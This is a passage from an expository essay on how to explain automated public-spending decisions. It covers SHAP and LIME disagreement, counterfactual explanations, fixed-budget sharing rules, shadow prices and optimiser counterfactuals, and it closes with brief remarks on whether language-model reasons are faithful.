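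Smaller technical choices can also change an explanation. In the bike example, Merrick and Taly estimated the hour's average credit at between −36 and 15 rentals with a random sample of 100 references, and between 0 and 5 with all their test data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) likewise finds that a fresh sample of background records can change the explanation for the same person and model. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, putting one input, age, into bands before explaining the results changed the predicted class for at most 5.8 per cent of people. But for between 45 and 94 per cent, the SHAP attribution changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. So an agency that uses bands such as "aged 70 to 79" to simplify its letters may also change the reasons in them.

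### When explanations disagree

An analyst who runs two explanation methods on the same case will often get two different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method, and 21 had often got conflicting explanations. They mostly cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the result.

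Krishna and colleagues then measured how often the methods differed on these points. They applied six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. One contained seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants whom the COMPAS score had rated. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods put the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse in a set of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 facts each, perhaps because there were more facts to rank. LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95 per cent of their top features on images, so the methods don't always disagree. However, spending models mostly work with tables.

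In a separate study, 14 practitioners said they had encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their own work. Seven settled these with a personal rule of thumb, such as preferring the method that was easiest to implement, and five described no way of settling them. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that the reasons a recipient gets could depend on which method the analyst prefers. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a model's builder can deliberately make LIME and SHAP explanations misleading.

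More recent results look similar. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds that LIME and SHAP agree on eight of the ten most important inputs to a credit-risk model, but not on their order. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh.

A reasonable reply is that two methods can differ without either being wrong. The four rows of credits for the woman with night support also disagree, but only because they compare her with different people. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace disagreements between methods to assumptions of this kind, such as the reference case and how the analyst alters the record. They argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to those assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Their argument seems right, and the checklist would help an auditor a good deal. It would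 help a recipient less, because she would still need somebody to decide which assumptions suit her question.

Explanations can differ even when the method's assumptions don't, because equally good models may reach the same result for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of these pairs, at least one of the top three inputs differed. An agency that changed vendors could therefore send a woman the same decision with new reasons, and both letters could accurately describe the model in use at the time.

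*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are closely related, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The bus column shows why. One model relies on remoteness and another, equally accurate, relies on the bus network. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the agency switches models, so it isn't stable, while one that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models. The agency can avoid both problems by leaving the two inputs unranked, but then the ranking is incomplete. That is probably the best option for a letter, which could say that the remote location and lack of buses together added €7,000.

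### What an attribution does not reveal

If an explanation says that family help added €5,000 to a person's predicted cost, she can't safely conclude that more family help would add more. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for SHAP and every other method whose credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline and which, in a model that only adds separate effects, credits each input as if it stood alone.

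The problem appears even in a model with a single input. Suppose a model predicts cost from the hours of help that a person's family gives each week. The woman gets 10 hours and her prediction is €20,000, while the average is €15,000. The whole difference, +€5,000, is attributed to hours of help because it is the only input. The attribution would be the same whether an extra hour of help would raise or lower her prediction. If the agency retrained the model and it predicted much higher costs for people with 40 hours of help, the average would rise and her attribution would shrink or turn negative, even though the predictions for people like her had not changed.

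In general, an analyst who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the model behaves near this person, including whether to raise or lower an input and whether the model responds to it at all. A credit of zero therefore does not prove that an input is harmless. In the earlier comparison with a remote person, the woman's remote home got zero credit, yet the model's prediction for her would fall by €10,000 if she moved to town.

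The theorem describes the worst case, and it applies only to models flexible enough to behave one way for cases close to the woman's and quite differently for others. Most neural networks are that flexible, but a simple table of points isn't, and most attribution methods handle such a table correctly. To test the methods in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 cases from each dataset, they moved one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions had indicated what the model would do. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and the model's slope at the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but there was no way to know beforehand when they would.

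An agency with access to its own model can run it again with different inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten inputs of a model whose output doesn't change too abruptly. The check would catch over 90 per cent of cases in which a 5 per cent change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1 per cent, with no false alarms. Most budget models would need very little computing for this. If a recipient asks how a change in one of her facts would affect the result, the agency should run the model with that fact changed instead of using an attribution method.

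### Do Shapley scores measure the right thing?

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that, for some models and cases, Shapley values give more importance to inputs that are provably irrelevant to a prediction than to relevant ones. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a tiny model in which the only input that matters scores 0 and an irrelevant one scores 0.25.

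Their numbers are abstract, but a housing scheme could have the same structure. Suppose people in the scheme get a flat €14,000, while everyone else gets €16,000 with night support and €8,000 without it. A woman in the scheme who needs night support gets €14,000, and would get the same if she didn't need it. If all four combinations are equally common, the average award is €13,000. SHAP attributes the €1,000 difference between her award and the average entirely to her night support and none of it to her being in the scheme, even though the scheme alone determined her amount.

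Being in the scheme gets a score of zero because SHAP averages two opposite effects. It puts her €1,000 above the average if the analyst knows nothing else about her, but takes €1,000 off once the analyst knows that she needs night support. This is a correct summary of how she compares with the population, but no recipient would read it that way. She would think that her need for night support had added €1,000 to her award, and might not check whether the agency was right to put her in the scheme. The disagreement is mostly about what "importance" ought to mean, and Huang and Marques-Silva's view is the better one for a letter that someone may want to contest.

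Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's rule but redefine v(S) as 1 if fixing the facts in S guarantees the result whatever the other facts are, and 0 otherwise. In the housing example, the scheme now scores 1 and night support scores 0, as they should. However, the scores are no longer amounts of money. For the woman with the €28,000 budget, only both needs together guarantee the result, so each scores ½ although the model adds more money for night support. If the agency treats any result within €10,000 as the same, night support scores 1 and the remote home scores 0, but someone has to choose that tolerance, as with the baseline.

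They also compared the old and new scores on 11 datasets, using 50 cases from each table of data and 20 from a set of handwritten digits. Average agreement ranged from 0 to 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings. They describe this as essentially no correlation. That is about right for the complex models that people most want explained, but too strong for the simplest ones, where agreement was fairly high. The test shows that the two kinds of score differ, but not that recipients would be better off with the new kind.

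Other repairs address different weaknesses. *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes a variance-based score to make attributions depend less on how the model treats people whose cases are very different from the one being explained. It is too early to say whether any of these repairs will replace SHAP, which Létoffé and colleagues complain is more popular than ever.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggested explaining decisions without describing the model's internal workings. They would tell a loan applicant that her income of £30,000 was too low and that she would have got the loan with £45,000. At the time they argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court has since found that it does contain such a right, and suggested that information similar to what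 they proposed might be enough to satisfy it.

To produce a counterfactual, an analyst picks the result the person wanted and has software try altered versions of their record. Of the versions that produce that result, the analyst keeps the one closest to the real record. This method doesn't use an average population or divide up a combined effect. Anyone with access to the model can check the answer by running the altered record through it, which makes counterfactuals much harder to get wrong than attributions.

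The difficulty with counterfactual explanations is that a single decision usually has many. Suppose the agency gives a case manager to everyone with a predicted cost of at least €12,000. A man who doesn't need night support or live somewhere remote has a predicted cost of €10,000, so he doesn't get one. He would have got one if he had needed night support (€18,000) or lived somewhere remote (€14,000). Which of these is closer to his real situation depends on how the agency compares a change in medical need with a house move, and no formula can settle that. With 40 yes-or-no facts about a person, there are 40 single changes and 780 pairs of changes to consider.

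The counterfactual the agency sends will shape what the man thinks of the system. If his letter mentions only night support, the rule will seem a sensible test of care needs, but if it mentions only the remote home, he may wonder why villagers get case managers and he doesn't. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several varied counterfactuals, since the smallest change is not always the most helpful to know.

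They list three purposes for an explanation: to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. The loan example appeals largely because it serves the third purpose, since people can sometimes earn more. That purpose fits care budgets badly, because nobody should try to need help at night. But the same statement is very useful for contesting a decision. If the man does need help at night and the assessor failed to record it, he now knows which fact to correct and that correcting it would get him a case manager.

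The purpose of an explanation also affects whether it should include facts that people can't change, such as age or a past diagnosis. Explanations of public spending decisions should include them. Wachter and colleagues say that a fact's relevance depends partly on whether the person can change it, and a designer who wants to give practical advice might leave the unchangeable ones out. "You would have received €2,000 more if you were under 65" is useless as advice, but a lawyer could use it to challenge the decision.

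The definition also holds every other fact constant, so it can describe a situation that is unlikely to occur. If the man moved to a remote village, he might lose the neighbour who checks on him at night and need paid support as well. Wachter and colleagues therefore allow counterfactuals that change several facts together, such as a person's income and career. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides the resulting change among those facts, including the part that comes from their combination. This could help a recipient who wants to know which of several corrections mattered most, but it brings back the problem of how to divide the €6,000.

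Even a perfect counterfactual describes only what the model does. Wachter and colleagues point out that such statements concern a system's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality", and give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. If a budget model used star signs, "you would have received more if you were a Capricorn" would be a faithful explanation, and the recipient would see that something was badly wrong. Bad rules are harder to spot when they use facts that seem relevant. Once claimants in Idaho had the dollar amounts, they could work out exactly how a different answer would change their budgets, but this did not show them how poor the data behind the amounts were.

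## Explaining how a fixed budget is divided

The home-support model predicts that a woman who needs help at night and lives in a remote home will cost €28,000 a year, and until now the agency has paid her that amount. Most agencies can't do this, because the legislature gives them a fixed sum. Suppose the fund is €56,000 and four people claim on it, with predicted needs of €28,000, €18,000, €14,000 and €10,000. The total is €70,000, so the agency pays everyone 80 per cent of their predicted need and the woman gets €22,400. Then a fifth person joins the scheme, also with a predicted need of €28,000. The total rises to €98,000, the fund covers about 57 per cent of it, and the woman gets €16,000.

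No explanation of her predicted need can account for any of the €6,400 she has lost. Against the same baseline as before, the SHAP values are still €6,250 for night support and €4,250 for her remote home. Both figures are correct, but they would be the same whether the agency awarded her €22,400, €16,000 or nothing.

### What the letter should contain

The woman also needs to see the allocation rule, which divides the fund in proportion to need as the ministry did for the towns, and the rise in total need that lowered the rate from 80 per cent to 57 per cent. If her own need had also changed, the agency could separate the effect of that change from the effect of the lower rate. The mayor's town in the earlier example needed €100,000 more than the year before but received €250,000 less. At the old rate, the extra need would have added €80,000, and the lower rate then reduced the grant by €330,000.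 If the rate change is applied first, the lower rate reduces the grant by €324,000 and the extra need adds €74,000. The agency should use the same order every time.

Counterfactual explanations also work differently when the fund is fixed. If an assessor had recorded another €1,000 of need for the woman, her grant would have risen by about €400, not the €570 she might expect at a rate of 57 per cent. Her extra need would have raised the total and so lowered the rate for everyone, including her. In a scheme with thousands of claimants, the effect on her own rate would be tiny, but any increase in her grant would still reduce other people's grants by the same amount in total.

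For the same reason, her payment depends on records that she isn't allowed to see. She would lose about €1,800 a year if an assessor mistakenly entered the fifth claimant's need as €28,000 instead of €18,000. The agency can show her why the rate fell by publishing the total and the number of people at each level of need, but only someone with access to the other claimant's file could find the error.

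Paying everyone the same percentage is also only one way to share a shortage. The agency could instead pay everyone the same amount, up to their need, or leave everyone short by the same amount:

| Predicted need | Same percentage | Same amount | Same shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| €28,000 (the woman) | €16,000 | €11,500 | €19,600 |
| €28,000 (the new claimant) | €16,000 | €11,500 | €19,600 |
| €18,000 | €10,286 | €11,500 | €9,600 |
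| €14,000 | €8,000 | €11,500 | €5,600 |
| €10,000 | €5,714 | €10,000 | €1,600 |

Each column adds up to €56,000 and uses the same predictions. All three rules are easy to explain, but the woman's grant varies by more than €8,000 between them. She gets the most under the equal shortfall rule, but that rule gives the person with the smallest need 16 per cent of their predicted need. To defend any of the rules, the agency would have to argue about what people in need owe each other when there isn't enough money, and the predictions are irrelevant to that argument.

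### Shadow prices

The rules so far share out money according to need. An optimiser shares it out according to what the money is expected to achieve. Suppose a council has €10 million and three proposals, and its analysts have scored the benefit of each in points:

| Proposal | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | €6 million | 9 | 1.5 |
| School meals | €5 million | 7 | 1.4 |
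| Library | €5 million | 6.5 | 1.3 |

If the council can fund any fraction of a proposal, the problem is what mathematicians call a linear programme. Writing c, m and l for the fractions funded, each between 0 and 1, the optimiser has to

maximise 9c + 7m + 6.5l, while keeping 6c + 5m + 5l ≤ 10.

The best plan pays for the whole clinic, spends the remaining €4 million on four-fifths of the school meals, and scores 14.6 points. Another €1 million would go to school meals and add 1.4 points. That gain is the *shadow price* of the budget, the extra benefit from one more unit of budget at the optimum.

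A shadow price gives the council a clear reason for refusing the library. Moving €1 million from school meals to the library would gain 1.3 points and lose 1.4. The library would have to score at least 7 points, or cost no more than about €4.64 million, to be worth funding. Every other proposal faces the same threshold of 1.4 points per million, so the council can show that it applied one standard to all of them.

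The same reasoning works when the benefit of extra money gradually declines. Tzikas, Ure and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Allocation under Stochastic Demands using Shrinking Horizon Optimization*, divide a fixed stock of goods between periods with uncertain demand. In the best division, every period that gets anything satisfies

value of one unit × chance that somebody wants the last unit = shadow price.

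The rule comes from a commercial setting, but a council could use it for places in care programmes. With a shadow price of 1.4, it would add places worth 2 points each until the chance of filling the next one fell to 70 per cent, and places worth 1.75 points until it fell to 80 per cent. It would offer no places worth less than 1.4 points. A manager whose programme shrank could then learn the council's estimate of the chance of filling her last few places, and could use her waiting list as evidence to dispute it.

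*Sensitivity analysis* is the standard way to find out how far such statements hold. It calculates how much a number can change before the plan or the shadow price changes. In the council's case, the shadow price of 1.4 applies to budgets between €6 million and €11 million. Below that range, the next million goes to the clinic and yields 1.5 points, and above it the next million goes to the library and yields 1.3. *Feature Selection for Data-driven Explainable Optimization* (2025) argues that sensitivity analysis requires a strong mathematical background. The tables that the software prints do require one, but any councillor can understand the statement "another million would have gone to school meals".

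At exactly €11 million, the last million was worth 1.4 points and the next is worth 1.3, so any price in between is mathematically valid. In *pyoptexplain*, Fellahi (2026) shows that this can confuse people who rely on the software. Three optimisation programs found the same best value for a standard test problem, but two put a price of about 2.27 on one of the limits and the third put 0. A council that changed its software could therefore report a different reason for a refusal, even though the plan was equally good. It can avoid this by solving the problem again with slightly more and slightly less money and reporting both results.

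### Projects that cannot be split

Suppose the council has to fund each proposal in full or not at all, because half a clinic is not much use. The clinic and either of the other proposals would together cost €11 million, which exceeds the budget. The best plan is now school meals and the library, which cost exactly €10 million and score 13.5 points. The council rejects the clinic, even though the clinic has the highest benefit and the best ratio of benefit to cost.

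If the budget rises to €11 million, the best plan is the clinic and school meals, with 16 points. The library loses its funding because the council has *more* money. This explanation is true and complete, but the librarian might well think someone made it up.

No single price can support these decisions. Applying the threshold of 1.4 would mean accepting the clinic and rejecting the library, but the best choice for a budget of €10 million is the reverse. Extra money also adds value in jumps, since another €900,000 adds nothing and another €1 million adds 2.5 points. Fellahi found that most optimisation programs return an error or a blank when a user requests a shadow price in such a problem, but that HiGHS, a widely used free program, returns 0. An official who took that 0 literally would tell the council that extra money was worthless.

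Fellahi's alternative is to change a limit, solve the whole problem again and compare the results. In his example, a factory assigns five jobs to three production lines at a total cost of 43. One of the lines has spare capacity, but one more unit would let it take another job and cut the total cost to 41. With indivisible projects, a limit can therefore be the reason for a decision even when it hasn't been reached, though people tend to assume otherwise.

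### The smallest change that would reverse a refusal

The clinic's managers may be less interested in the council's overall plan than in what would have got them funded. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, adapt counterfactual explanations to optimisers and distinguish three kinds. They studied problems with divisible amounts, but the definitions also fit the clinic:

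- A *weak* counterfactual is a change after which at least one of the best plans includes the clinic. If the clinic's benefit were 13.5 points instead of 9, funding it alone would tie with school meals and the library. The council could still choose the other plan.
- A *strong* counterfactual is a change after which every best plan includes the clinic. Any benefit above 13.5 points would do.
- A *relative* counterfactual is a change after which a plan with the clinic is good enough, by a standard set in advance. If the council would accept 90 per cent of its best score, the clinic would need 12.15 points.

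The difference between weak and strong counterfactuals matters to applicants. If the council tells the clinic only what would produce a tie, the clinic could meet the target next year and be refused again. An agency that gives this kind of advice should use the strong version. Relative counterfactuals are much quicker to compute, as Kurtz and colleagues showed on a large set of standard problems, but they are useful only if the agency would accept a plan that falls short of its best.

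Even without a higher benefit, the clinic would be funded if it cost €5 million, if the budget were €11 million, or if either school meals or the library cost €1 million less. Of these, the clinic's managers control only the clinic's own cost. When the council asks software for the smallest change that would get the clinic funded, it therefore has to specify which numbers may change. Otherwise, the software may return advice about somebody else's project.

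*Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ten items, each with a cost and a weight. The aim is to reach a total weight of 2,358 at the lowest cost, and the best choice is three items costing 2,701. For each of the other seven, the researchers looked for the smallest change in weights that would make it part of every best choice. For one item, that change made all three chosen items slightly lighter and left the item's own weight the same. A similar explanation would tell an applicant that they would have won if their competitors had been a little worse, which may well be true.

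Engelhardt and colleagues also argue that simple ratios are a poor guide to which items nearly won. Their chosen example doesn't support this, because the item they describe as good value for its weight is the worst value of the ten, but other items in the same table do. An item with a weight of 256 and a cost of 356 needed a total change of 64, while one with a weight of 135 and a cost of 235, which is clearly worse value, needed only 44. How close an item comes to winning depends on how well it fits with the others.

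Finding these explanations can be harder than making the original decision, because the software has to solve the allocation problem again for every change it tests. Engelhardt and colleagues proved that the task belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than the allocation problem. They tried 960 test cases of 10 to 40 items and let the weights change by up to 5 per cent. Their method found the smallest change in 668 cases and reported in 250 that no change within the limit would work. In the other 42, it ran out of time after ten hours. A ministry choosing between several hundred projects could probably compute its plan in minutes and still be unable to give rejected applicants an exact counterfactual.

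*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, October 2026) presents a faster approximate method, which tries many altered versions of the problem and uses a decision tree to guess where the nearest successful one lies. On 125 problems that both methods could handle, the typical time fell from 989 seconds to 21, and the typical change was less than 3 per cent larger than the one from the exact method. In another 13 cases, the new method found no explanation although one existed. It also works on problems with 50 possible sites for facilities, but nobody can yet compute the exact answers there for comparison. An agency that uses an approximate method should say that a certain change would have been enough, without claiming that it was the smallest such change.

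A simpler option is for the council to require that the plan include the clinic and then recalculate the total. The best plan with the clinic scores 9 points instead of 13.5, so funding the clinic would reduce the total benefit by a third. Kurtz and colleagues recommend using this kind of what-if analysis alongside counterfactuals because it is generally much easier to compute. The result is probably also the most useful thing to tell a councillor, who wants to know what the town would give up.

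### Why this plan and not another

People often ask about an optimiser's plan by proposing a different one. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, turn such a question into an extra requirement and look for the smallest set of requirements that cannot all be met. In the council's case, four requirements conflict:

- The plan must include the clinic.
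- It must cost no more than €10 million.
- It must score at least 13.5 points.
- It must fund each proposal fully or not at all.

If the council drops any one of the four requirements, it can meet the other three. For example, if it allowed partial funding, it could fund the clinic and four-fifths of the school meals, for a score of 14.6. So the clinic lost because of the rule that a project must be funded fully or not at all, and its managers can now question that rule. Perhaps the council could spread the school meals over a longer period, in which case it didn't need the rule.

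Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on timetables and degree plans, not budgets. They had a language model put the conflicting requirements into words. For degree plans, the model mentioned 84 per cent of the relevant requirements when it also received a map of how they were connected, and 64 per cent when it received only a list.

They also asked why a degree plan did not put a course in the third semester, which would have been just as good. No conflict prevented it, so the correct answer was that the planner could have chosen either option. A language model without the method invented a clash with courses placed earlier in the plan. Ties like this matter in public spending because a refused applicant may have lost to an equally good plan that the software happened to find first. Kurtz and colleagues suggest explaining such cases by criteria outside the optimisation model. That is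 reasonable if officials used those criteria to choose between the plans. Otherwise, the refusal was arbitrary, and giving a reason afterwards would hide that.

Many spending decisions combine a forecast with an optimiser, and an explanation then has to go back through both. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023), in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, study systems that judge each plan by how it would have done in similar past situations:

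expected cost of a plan = the sum, over past cases, of (similarity to the present × the plan's cost in that case).

Suppose a council is choosing between a flood plan and last year's winter emergency plan. The flood plan would have cost €2 million in past wet winters and €6 million in cold ones, while last year's plan would have cost €5 million and €3 million. Based on this winter's forecasts, the wet winters get 70 per cent of the weight, so the expected cost is €3.2 million for the flood plan and €4.4 million for last year's plan. The expected costs would be equal if the wet winters got half the weight. Forel and colleagues' method searches for the smallest change in the forecasts that would make last year's plan at least as good, such as a river level 20 centimetres lower. A councillor who prefers last year's plan then knows which forecast to challenge. If last year's plan would have cost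 more than the flood plan in every past winter, no such change exists, and the council has a very strong reason to drop it.

Some explanation methods approximate an optimiser as they would any other model. A LIME explanation of each project's funding might imply that raising the budget by only €2 million would add €3 million to the clinic and €4 million to the library. In *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025) argue that ignoring the structure of the problem makes explanations unreliable. Their method explains the individual decisions and the overall result together, so that the explanations fit that structure.

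### Telling losing projects how they did

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on local projects and the city funds the winners. The people behind losing projects may want to try again. In *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023), Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues measure how far a losing project fell short by the changes that would have made it win: a lower cost, more votes, or supporters not voting for rival projects.

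Many cities use a simple rule that goes down the list from the most votes to the fewest and funds each project that still fits. Suppose the budget is €1 million. A park costing €600,000 gets 900 votes, a playground costing €500,000 gets 700 and a crossing costing €400,000 gets 600. The city funds the park, finds that the playground no longer fits, and funds the crossing. The playground's supporters see that they lost to a project with fewer votes, and the measures explain why:

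- The playground would have won if it had cost €100,000 less.
- It would have won with 201 more votes, because it would then have come ahead of the park.
- It would have won if 201 of its supporters had not also voted for the park.

The playground needed many more votes to be funded, but a cheaper set of swings might have succeeded, so the group should work on the cost next year. The advice about rival projects is more awkward, because it means telling residents that they hurt their favourite project by voting honestly for another one they liked. A city might prefer not to advertise this, but it is true of the voting rule and a good reason to consider other rules.

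One alternative, the Method of Equal Shares, gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it between them. Suppose a project costs €20,000 and its 300 supporters have €50 each left after paying for other projects. They can raise only €15,000. To cover the other €5,000, they would need 50 more supporters with €100 each left, or 100 more with €50 each. This explains more than a vote count does, since part of the reason the project lost is that its supporters had already got other things they wanted. It also comes close to a justification, at least for residents who accept that everyone should have an equal say over the money.

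### Budget rules that people can read

Another approach is to replace the optimiser with a rule that is simple enough to publish. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) uses small decision trees that set a budget for each category of project according to current conditions, and managers then choose projects within each category. Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten (2026), in *Sparse Linear Surrogates for Interpretable Budget Allocation*, use short formulas instead. In their example, a factory splits its money between maintenance and new products by the rule

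maintenance share = 0.2 + 0.6 × share of production disrupted by breakdowns.

Maintenance gets 26 per cent of the budget if breakdowns disrupt a tenth of production, and 50 per cent if they disrupt half. A decision tree with a single split might treat both cases the same.

A parliament could debate a rule like this, which it could never do with an optimiser's code. It could decide that the flat 20 per cent was too low. Analysts could also tell it how much less benefit the readable rule would bring than the optimiser, which is a more honest basis for choosing than a general claim that simple models are as good. The tests so far used only invented data, with 16 items in four categories. The formulas sometimes did better than the trees, but the more complicated formulas tended to fit the training examples closely and do worse on new ones. A readable rule for categories also doesn't explain why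 one maintenance job got money and another didn't. Somebody still has to choose between projects within each category, which raises the same problems as the clinic and library example.

### Models of whole budgets

A few researchers have tried to model how an entire national budget is divided. The OECD found no government using AI to target spending at several policy goals at once, so these are research models rather than systems that set funding.

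Valle-Cruz, Fernandez-Cortez and Gil-Garcia (2022), in *From E-budgeting to smart budgeting*, combine a neural network with a genetic algorithm. The network learns from international data how patterns of public spending are associated with economic growth, inflation and inequality. The genetic algorithm then searches for a better mix of spending to suggest. It starts with random budgets, keeps those for which the network predicts the best results, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats this many times.

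A legislator could learn which outcomes the model was meant to improve and what the network predicts for the suggested budget and for the current one. She could also ask for a prediction for a budget that moves, say, 1 per cent of the total from defence to health. But this kind of search doesn't produce a shadow price, and it doesn't prove that no better budget exists. If the analysts ran it again and got a different mix with a similar score, they would have no basis in the model for preferring either one. An attribution could show that health spending raised the predicted growth rate, but the legislator would still not know whether health spending makes economies grow.

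Omar Guerrero and Gonzalo Castañeda's Policy Priority Inference is based on a theory of how governments work. Its inputs include the past values of many development indicators (such as school enrolment or child mortality), the government's targets for them, and a network of links through which progress on one indicator can help or hinder another. In the simulation, a central government tries to close the gaps between the indicators and their targets by dividing money between officials, each responsible for one indicator. It adjusts the division as it sees the results. The officials may use the money well or divert some of it, depending on how likely they are to be caught. In later work on many countries, Guerrero and Castañeda found gaps that more spending alone would not close.

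This model can give a legislator better answers because its parts correspond to things she can question. If it predicts that doubling the water budget will barely improve access to water, she can ask whether the reason is diverted money, a conflict with another goal or a programme that has never worked well. An analyst can rerun the simulation with stricter monitoring to see how the result changes. However, the answers are only as reliable as the assumptions about how officials behave and how the indicators affect each other, and the model would produce equally detailed explanations if those assumptions were wrong.

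The lack of data on what policies achieve is a general problem. Hasan, Cao Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-objective optimization framework for sustainable transitions*, model 100 policies that affect 30 social and environmental targets. Each policy receives between 0 and 4 units of money, from a total of 300, and affects five targets on average, some of them for the worse. Since there is no standard way to measure these effects, they are drawn at random, as is the importance of each target. In this imaginary system, extra money helps less as the budget grows, and the results depend mostly on the budget, the number of links between policies and targets, and the strength of the policies. These findings are about systems of this type, and Hasan and colleagues present the model as a first step towards a tool for policymakers. To use it for a real budget, a government would have to replace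 the random effects with evidence about what each policy does, and the random importance values with decisions about how much each target matters.

### Whether the money causes the benefit

How an optimiser divides a budget depends on the estimated benefits, which governments usually work out from past spending. Suppose a ministry has data from two regions. The north pays for 2,000 home visits by nurses and has 10 avoidable deaths a year, while the south pays for 6,000 visits and has 18. A model trained on these figures would predict two more deaths for every extra 1,000 visits. But the south pays for more visits because its people are sicker. If every 1,000 visits prevents one death, the south would have had 24 deaths without any visits.

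An optimiser using this model would cut the visits to zero. Every explanation would describe the model correctly but would not help anyone find its mistake. A feature attribution would show that visits raise the predicted number of deaths, a partial dependence plot would show a rising line, and a counterfactual would show that the visits would have kept their funding if the model had predicted fewer deaths from them. To find the mistake, someone has to ask why the south had more visits, or look at what happened when a region expanded its visits for an unrelated reason.

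A more common and less obvious mistake is an estimate that is slightly too high, and optimisers tend to select projects with such estimates. Suppose twenty projects are all actually worth 7 points, and the analysts' estimates are off by up to a point in either direction. The optimiser will fund the projects with estimates near 8, which will deliver only 7 on average. The explanation would still look right, because each funded project did have a higher estimate than the ones refused.

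Fellahi's software checks whether small errors would change the plan by altering the inputs by 1 or 5 per cent and solving the problem again. In the council's divisible plan, if the analysts had overestimated the school meals by 5 per cent and underestimated the library by 5 per cent, the library should have got the remaining €4 million. The council should say so in its letter to the library, because "we judged the other project slightly better, and it was close" is a more accurate reason than a threshold of 1.4. But the check can't detect that cause and effect have been reversed. Home visits would still look harmful if their figures changed by 5 per cent.

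### Whose benefits count

Even with perfect estimates, somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit. The council's points could combine better health and better learning. Suppose the clinic scores 9 for health, school meals score 4 for health and 3 for learning, and the library scores 0.5 for health and 6 for learning. If the council weights health and learning equally, the totals are the 9, 7 and 6.5 points used above. The clinic then gives the most points per million, so it is funded first when funding is divisible. If the council counts learning 20 per cent more heavily, the library yields 1.54 points per million, school meals 1.52 and the clinic 1.5. The best plan is then to fund the library and school meals in full and give the clinic nothing.

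An analyst can calculate that the plan changes when learning counts about 17 per cent more than health. The council should know this before it votes, because it means that a small difference in values decides whether the town gets a clinic. But no calculation can show whether 17 per cent is too much or too little. The analyst could try to infer the weights from the council's past budgets, which would show which priorities earlier councils acted on. It wouldn't show that those priorities were right, and voters may have replaced those councils because they disagreed with them.

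A counterfactual explanation can reveal such a choice. The Netherlands used optimisation to help set flood-safety standards for 53 areas protected by dikes. Kurtz and colleagues suggest telling the managers of an area what change in its population or economic value would have given it a higher level of safety. Managers of an area with many people and cheap houses might learn that it would have got better protection if its property had been worth more. There may be a good argument for counting property, because floods destroy it and the country has to pay. But residents could reasonably reply that their lives are worth as much as anyone else's, and parliament should settle that question.

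Boston's public schools used an optimiser to design new bus routes and school hours that would have saved $12 million a year. The share of high-school pupils starting before 8 a.m., generally considered too early for teenagers, would have fallen from 74 per cent to 6 per cent. But 85 per cent of schools would have had to change their hours, typically by an hour, and the families who stood to lose objected so strongly that the city dropped the plan. Kurtz and colleagues present this as a case where explanations are needed, but these families rejected the trade-off itself. Better explanations might have helped a little, but knowing how the optimiser reached its answer doesn't help a parent who has to leave for work before the new school day begins.

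Dutch railway staff had a similar complaint about the schedules that an optimiser produced for them in 2006. They found the work boring because every day was nearly the same. The staff eventually accepted the schedules, but only after the planners had both explained them better and changed the optimiser's objective.

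## Reasons written by language models

A language model can give a decision and a reason for it in the same reply, with almost no extra effort, whereas analysts have to work out the reasons for an optimiser's plan after it is produced.

Analysts produce SHAP values, LIME weights and counterfactual explanations by running a model on altered inputs and recording what changes. These measurements can mislead, but a language model's stated reason isn't based on any measurement. The model generates the reason in the same way as the answer, one piece of text at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of everything that came before. Because it learned from text that people wrote, the reason resembles one a person might give, but nothing in this process guarantees *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output.

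A reason that a model writes after its answer cannot have affected that answer, because the model has already produced "Yes" and is now producing whatever plausibly follows it. If the model writes its reasoning first, the answer can depend on that reasoning, though the model might have given the same answer without it.

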